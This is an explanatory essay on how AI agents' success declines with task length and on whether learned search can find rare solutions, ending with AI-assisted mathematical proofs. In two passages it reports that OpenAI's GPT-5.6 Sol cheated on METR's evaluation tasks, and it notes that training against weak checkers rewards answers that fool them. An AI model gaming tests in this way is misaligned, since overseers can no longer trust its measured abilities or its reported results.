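LeCun's slides cite a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, who tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59 per cent of pairs of three-digit numbers but only 4 per cent of pairs of four-digit numbers. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If the error rate per product had stayed constant, and ignoring the additions, GPT-4 should have got about 39 per cent of the four-digit problems right, rather than 4 per cent. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training instead of carrying out the procedure.

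That result is now out of date. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues taught a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They first trained it on written-out steps and then gradually removed them.

The dispute revived in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models collapse on large puzzles. The team, at Apple, used four puzzles whose size it could vary:

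- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of $n$ discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checker jumping.** Two rows of $n$ checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- **River crossing.** Actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
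- **Blocks world.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which scores fell to zero, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

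In the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well with up to five or six discs and failed completely with slightly more. Part of this drop arises because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that solves six discs (63 moves) 80 per cent of the time, with a constant error rate per move, would solve eight discs 41 per cent of the time and ten discs 3 per cent. A steep drop therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning ability. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

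*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by a Claude model, argues that the test failed to separate reasoning ability from the ability to write out long solutions, which did not fit into the models' output. This objection holds for the largest towers but not for those where the collapse began. At about ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution fit into 64,000 tokens, and an eight-disc solution needs only 255 moves.

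The reply's objection to the river-crossing results is much stronger. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the Apple team had marked models as failing puzzles that cannot be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. In the Tower of Hanoi, it still struggled at around eight discs, even when the experimenters divided the puzzle into parts. Of the four collapses, the one on river crossings was thus largely a mistake in the test, but the one on the Tower of Hanoi was real for the models of the time.

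### Long answers and hard searches

The puzzles also mix two kinds of difficulty, the length of the solution and the amount of search needed to find it. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution but needs no search. With an even number of discs, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along in the same direction on every other move, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Like Newell and Simon's algebra problem, it has a branching factor of one for anyone who knows the rule. Twenty discs take at least 1,048,575 moves, but a short computer program can print them all, so a model allowed to write and run code has little need to work through a long chain of steps itself.

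Blocks world, by contrast, has short solutions, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. Shojaee and colleagues noticed the difference in their own results, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

LeCun's argument concerns the first kind of difficulty, and the best way to test it is with tasks that need no search. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

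All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this part of the study, the mid-sized Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they put more wrong totals into it, the models made more new mistakes. Apparently, a model that predicts likely text will continue a series of errors with another error. Larger models handled long records better but were just as prone to this effect.

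Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also handle far more words in a single turn than models that had to answer immediately, which failed with more than about six. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If error rates were constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900.

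Sinha and colleagues also turn LeCun's formula round to ask how long a task a model can finish with probability $s$ if each step succeeds with probability $p$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For an even chance of completing the task without error, this gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. A gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a test of single questions can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible. In a search tree, by contrast, a machine ten times as fast can look only a step or two further ahead.

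*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that success fell geometrically with task length, as LeCun's formula predicts. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the ability of the model. For every model, success fell most steeply on a task of successive edits to a cipher, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it.

Making a task longer can make the same steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers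 in the prompt. In the long version, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the error rate had stayed the same after the first 24 steps.

So on tasks like these, where nobody corrects anything, small or older models often do worse than LeCun's formula with a constant $e$.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested the voting calculation in practice on a large task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model without extended reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. They made a separate call to the model for each try at a move, giving it the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and asking for the next move and the resulting position. They left out the rest of the history, so old mistakes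 and long records could not make the model's answers less reliable.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single try fails with probability $e$ and wrong answers always agree, the probability of selecting the wrong answer with a lead of $k$ votes is about $(e/(1-e))^k$. If one try in 1,000 is wrong, a system that accepts the first answer has about a $10^{-456}$ chance of finishing 1,048,575 moves without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises this chance to 35 per cent, and requiring three raises it to 99.9 per cent. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

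The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for $s$ steps grows in proportion to $s \ln s$, as in merge sort. This holds only if there are few steps between votes. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves before a vote, two calls would rarely agree on a flawless list, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the task would take about 22,000 times as much computation at the same error rate.

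The errors were nearly independent. In a trial with 10,000 random positions, the model never failed twice on the same one. In the full run, however, the model repeatedly had trouble with a few moves, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, so the system discarded long or badly formatted answers regardless of their content. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Shared mistakes may also explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally on their task.

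The experiment refutes the claim that small errors must make a language model fail over long chains. It only added a simple program around an unmodified model. But people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a complete description of the position fits into a few lines. In most real jobs, nobody has done that work beforehand. Working on isolated steps also has a drawback, which *LEAD* (2026) calls the no-recovery bottleneck. If the vote picks a wrong position, later calls have no record that would reveal the mistake.

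### Measuring practical tasks in human time

Practical work rarely consists of equal steps, so METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It runs AI agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating their success to the human time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

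METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. The horizon for 80 per cent success was four to six times shorter but doubled just as fast. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes.

Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents might do worse on longer tasks simply because they fail at a constant rate for every minute that a person would need. An agent's 50 per cent horizon would then be its half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, which has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a half-life of one day has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a task that would take a person two days. The model implies that the 80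 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, fairly close to the quarter that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would fit tasks made up of many parts, where failing any one part can mean failing the whole task.

People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant rate would give 6.25 per cent at 12 hours. But 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4 per cent and the gap is wider than he thought.

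### Tests of the half-life

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change. If $T$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the probability of finishing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 0.5^{(t/T)^k}.$$

The failure rate is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

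| Length of task | $k = 1$ | $k = 0.6$ (AI agents) | $k = 0.37$ (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents thus do much better on very long tasks than a half-life implies, and worse on short ones. The difference is greatest where users need high reliability. With a constant failure rate, the horizon for 99 per cent success is 1/69 of the 50 per cent horizon, but with $k$ at 0.6 it is about 1/1,160. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord considers the 99 per cent horizons deeply uncertain. On METR's curve, success on very long tasks falls as a power of their length, much more slowly than exponential decay.

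A failure rate that falls across many tasks does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because the rate on each task may be constant. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half a half-life of one hour. Agents then fail in 28 per cent of attempts during the first hour and in 22 per cent of the remaining attempts during the second, because most of the remaining attempts are at the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that whenever METR's type of curve is shallow enough to suggest a falling rate, some mixture of tasks with constant rates would produce exactly the same curve. Tasks with rising rates could also produce it.

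Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs, which give more information. He found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and some evidence that it rises for several leading models. This result depends on the assumption that the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task, which his own arithmetic experiment contradicts.

The results for GPT-5 in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run were like a coin toss, all six would agree on only 3 per cent of tasks, not two-thirds. GPT-5 failed mostly because some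 tasks were beyond it, and less often because it slipped on a task it could do. A more capable model would help with the tasks that were beyond GPT-5, but voting would not.

Current systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, but nobody has shown that the decline is exponential in practical work. Exponential decay describes chains well when every step can fail and nothing repairs a failure. For mixed collections of real tasks, the data rule out a single half-life for each model but do not establish the shape of the curve.

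### How fast the failure rate is falling

The horizon has grown faster since METR's first paper. A doubling every 207 days is a little more than a threefold increase each year. In 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* calculated a recent increase of about tenfold a year, or about one doubling every three and a half months. It used METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks with more long ones. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computation.

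Since then the models have come close to the limit of what the test can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

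Even the lowest of these figures implies fast progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon grew from 59 minutes to 11.3 hours, doubling about every four and a half months. In Ord's simple model, the chance of failing during an hour of human work fell from about 51 per cent to 6 per cent in those 16 months. The comparison is rough, since METR changed its tasks in between and does not regard any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which at least does not suggest a slowdown.

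The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to look for information. They did much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of running automatic tests. The people who set the human times were skilled but new to each project, so an experienced employee may finish an eight-hour task much faster. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points.

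At the recent pace, a horizon of 11.3 hours would grow to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in a little under three years. At the pace of METR's first paper, this would take a little over four years. Reaching the same length with 99 per cent reliability would take about six more doublings if the failure rate is constant, and about ten if Hamilton's curve is right.

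## Whether learned guidance can find rare solutions in huge spaces

GPT-5 failed METR's longer tasks mostly because some of them were too hard for it, and careful checking does not help a system that never comes across the right solution. Lighthill thought that machines could search large spaces effectively only with heuristics people supplied. Programs for Go and chess have since learned superhuman heuristics for themselves, and open problems in mathematics are now a much harder test.

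### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned their heuristics

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The computer scientist John Tromp calculated in 2016 that the game has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. A player typically has about 250 moves to choose from, and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, which gives about $10^{360}$ possible games.

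DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its policy network assigns a probability to each legal move. DeepMind first trained this network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and its predictions were correct 57 per cent of the time. A search that looks ten moves ahead has about $10^{24}$ sequences to examine if it considers every legal move, but only about ten million if it considers the five most likely moves at each turn.

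Narrowing the choice to five options at each of 150 moves still leaves about $10^{105}$ games. AlphaGo therefore also has a value network, which estimates from the position alone who is likely to win. This estimate lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

AlphaZero, the successor that started from the rules alone, combines the two estimates in a tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

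$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

Here $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, $n$ is the number that chose this move, and $c$ is a constant. $Q$ is the average value of the positions that followed the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often.

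Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 60 per cent and another, untried move 1 per cent. Suppose also that the likelier move has an average value of 0.5, the untried move's value counts as 0, and $c$ is 1. Ignoring all other moves, the search keeps choosing the likelier move for about 2,600 simulations, until the growing $\sqrt{N}$ raises the untried move's score above the likelier one's. So the search delays trying a move that the policy underrates, but does not exclude it.

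The search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone because it looks ahead. AlphaZero learns from this difference. It plays against itself, with 800 simulations per move, and then trains the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game. The improved network guides a better search, which supplies better examples for the next round. In 2017 a version for Go, trained without human games, won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee. People supplied the rules, the network's design and the training procedure, but no knowledge of good play.

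Learned guidance can greatly reduce the number of positions a chess program needs to search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. It examined about 1/875 as many positions, but the reduction in computation was smaller because a large network does far more arithmetic for each position.

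AlphaZero's training also covered only a tiny fraction of possible chess positions. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) says AlphaZero needed about 20 million games to overtake Stockfish. At 80 moves a game and 800 simulations a move, that is about $10^{12}$ positions, or one in $10^{31}$ of those that Shannon estimated for chess.

Learned guidance can also have weaknesses that self-play never reveals. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games by encircling a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Human amateurs then beat KataGo with the same method.

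### Strong chess with no search

If a network's estimates are good enough, a program may not need to search at all. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 score the legal moves in positions from ten million human games, then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. The program rates each legal move once, without searching through the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the highest rating.

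This program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It did not fully match Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues did not know whether a larger network would. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes their method as distilling a search-based program into a network. Stockfish still did the searching, but before the game, and the network can use the results in positions that Stockfish never analysed.

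Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reaches a similar level without Stockfish's help. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of its networks plays at grandmaster level using its policy alone. That network, too, learned from the results of tree searches during self-play.

Search still adds considerable strength. The best chess programs in April 2026 all used it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a list that rated Stockfish 3,652 and Leela 3,444. Stockfish has used a small neural network to score positions since 2020, so its lead comes from combining fast search with learned evaluation. According to the same paper, no known language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

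### One reward at the end of a long sequence

Board games are unusually well suited to learning. Every game of Go has a winner, so even random play produces a useful result each time. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent of its own strength. A search for a proof, by contrast, may produce only failures.

Suppose a task consists of $H$ choices with two options each, and the learner gets a reward only if it makes the one correct sequence of choices. A learner that guesses at random has a $1/2^H$ chance of success per attempt, so it needs about $2^H$ attempts on average, or about $10^{12}$ for 40 choices. Until the first success, every attempt earns zero reward, so reinforcement learning has no rewarded choices to make more likely.

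Training on text gives a pretrained model a better starting point than random guessing. If it makes each of $H$ choices correctly with probability $q$, it needs about $1/q^H$ attempts to get them all right.

| Chance of each right choice | Attempts for 40 choices | Attempts for 400 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10^{12}$ | $3 \times 10^{120}$ |
| 90% | 68 | $2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 99% | 1.5 | 56 |

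If the chance of making each choice correctly is 90 per cent, 1,000 attempts at the 40-choice task produce about 15 successes. Reinforcement learning can make the choices in those successful attempts more likely. If this raises the chance of each correct choice to 95 per cent, about one attempt in eight succeeds, so the next round of training has far more successful attempts to reinforce.

The growth is still exponential, so longer tasks require better accuracy or feedback along the way. With a check after every choice, even blind guessing would need only about 80 guesses for 40 choices.

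Foster and colleagues formalized this idea in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). They define coverage as how much probability the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives to good answers. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that any method that gets its answers by sampling from the base model must run longer as coverage gets worse. More reward data cannot remove this dependence. Even when a few rewards would be enough in principle to identify a good answer, a learner may be unable to compute which answers to try.

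The paper also describes an algorithm that comes close to this limit, and shows that the limit can be much lower when a method builds an answer piece by piece. This requires further assumptions about how the model represents its task. In the example, the relevant quantity falls from $1/0.9^{40}$, or about 68, for the complete sequence to $1/0.9$, or about 1.1, for a single choice.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds anything new

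Reinforcement learning might only make a model better at finding answers it could already produce. Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems than the base models with many attempts.

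An invented example shows how both results can be true. A base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any single attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves two problems on average and the trained model solves 72. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 98 and the trained model solves 80.

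Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already plausibly produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning. They concluded that current methods had not yet brought out truly new abilities, though better methods might.

However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a model given longer reinforcement learning solved some kinds of puzzle that its base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones, can also give a model abilities its base model lacks.

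Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues tested one type of curriculum, in which the model is given part of a correct solution and has to finish it. In the 40-choice task, a trainer could reveal the first 35 choices, and a learner guessing blindly would need about 32 attempts to find the last five. The trainer then reveals only 30, and so on. If the learner retains each part, eight stages take about 256 attempts instead of $10^{12}$. But this works only when somebody already has the solution, so for an unsolved problem the easier tasks have to be different problems.

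The dispute depends partly on what counts as new. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so in a trivial sense almost every proof is already in its distribution. A few hundred samples cannot distinguish a proof with a probability of one in a billion from one the model could never write. Even if training only raises the chance of an answer from one in a million to one in two, someone who makes ten attempts will see a new ability. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore good evidence about how the tested methods work, but they don't establish a limit on what repeated rounds of training and search can reach.

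### AlphaProof and proofs that a computer checks

Open problems in mathematics directly test whether learned guidance can find rare solutions, because the training data can't contain the answers. Lean, a programming language for proofs, also provides a fast and reliable source of reward. Its kernel, a small trusted core, checks every step against fixed logical rules.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. The statement to prove takes the place of the chess position, and a move is a proof step, such as "argue by induction". After each step, Lean shows what remains to be proved. A step can introduce any formula, so there is no fixed list of legal moves. Instead, a language model proposes a few steps, and a tree search explores them. The model also estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be.

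To give AlphaProof enough practice, DeepMind used another model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. For an especially hard problem, the system generates many variants, practises on those it can solve, and works towards the original. These variants give it the graded series of problems that Minsky wanted learning machines to have.

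At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of more than 600 contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. However, Olympiad problems always have a fairly short solution that the problem setters know.

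Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May 2026 a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that cost applies to every problem the agent attempted, each success cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $12,000 at $300 per attempt. Language models propose proof strategies and the proof assistant Lean verifies each step, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

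Two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, also got results from publicly available models. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier. The model could evidently produce the right steps, but how likely it was to do so depended on the wording of the prompt.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$, more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had found an infinite family of counterexamples.

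Nobody could have found these point sets by placing points and counting. In an explicit version from *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), $\delta$ is only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, so $n$ must have about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits for $n^\delta$ to reach even 2. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

The model found the counterexamples through algebraic reasoning. Erdős's best construction was a rescaled square grid, which can be described with complex numbers such as $3 + 4i$. Some fractions of this kind, such as $(3+4i)/5$, have length exactly 1, so adding one to a point moves it by one unit. The more numbers of length 1 there are, the more neighbours each point can have at that distance. The model replaced this number system with a sequence of ever larger ones, in which the number of elements of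 length 1 grows exponentially, and then mapped the resulting points back onto the plane.

Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to several earlier groups of number theorists, and identify the new step as letting the number systems grow without limit. Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so they had less reason to look for counterexamples. The sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look" appears in the model's written reasoning, after the idea that enormous algebraic complexity might be a source of counterexamples.

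People contributed little to the discovery. OpenAI says it gave a collection of Erdős problems to a general-purpose model, without a separate program to search through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to improve the exposition. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal version in Lean, which assumes two older theorems without proving them.

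OpenAI did not report the cost or the model's results on the rest of the collection. It later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computation. Solving one problem out of many is weaker evidence for learned guidance than solving a problem chosen in advance, because a large collection may happen to include problems that suit the model.

### The Jacobian counterexample

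A result from July 2026 is a purer example of a solution that is easy to check but hard to find. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about sets of polynomials that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a set measures how much it stretches space at each point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials turns the new list back into the original.

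Anthropic's model Fable helped find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Verifying it only requires checking that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in his post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

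Three polynomials of degree 6 in three variables have 252 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{120}$ combinations, the same as Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{103}$ years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, which implies the best possible limits on how far the distribution of prime numbers strays from its estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude.

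It followed several partial results. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an August attempt that failed but raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version, which human experts had worked through and understood.

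Alpöge contributed much more to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis than any person did to the unit distance result. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then far outpaced him. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains the step that Alpöge credits to Claude. A known proof of a related theorem uses polynomials with repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating them with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

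*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts these months of repeated, expert-guided work with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't show that a model can solve such a problem alone. But Alpöge's guidance also differed greatly from the heuristics Lighthill described, because Alpöge did not know the proof and could not have written down rules for finding it.

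The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean and contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran it through several independently written checkers.

Nobody could write an argument of this length in one attempt. Suppose each lemma took 68 tries. If only the complete proof could be checked, the number of attempts would have about 1.5 million digits. If Lean checked each lemma separately, the total would be about 56 million. Lean cannot identify which lemmas will be useful, however, so the guidance of Claude and Alpöge mattered in choosing them.

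Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used, so we can infer little from the proof about how efficient the search was. The search can't have been close to exhaustive, since no amount of computing would be enough for that.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a panel of experienced forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem, one of the seven with a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of this one. Experts evidently cannot judge from a problem's age or fame how hard it will be for a guided search.

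A proof can also be correct before anyone can explain it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results that appeared on the same day. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from end to end. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary language ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that figure a joke and that the text is about 60,000 pages long.

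### Fields without a quick check

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams instead considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

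Much depends on how reliable the test is. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If one answer in 68 is right and the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others, 60 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If only one answer in a million is right, the same checker accepts about 10,000 wrong answers for every right one. For most accepted answers to be right, the checker must accept wrong answers even more rarely than right ones occur. The proof checker Lean meets this condition, but a panel of experts reading business plans does not. Training against a weak checker also rewards answers that fool it, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

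Even in mathematics, the guarantee covers only what someone has written in formal language. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow does not match its written proof. Lawyers and historians usually have no formal statement to check.

AI models can sometimes check informal work, though with less certainty. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A model that can find errors in an argument that long may be a useful checker elsewhere, but it may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model whose work it checks.

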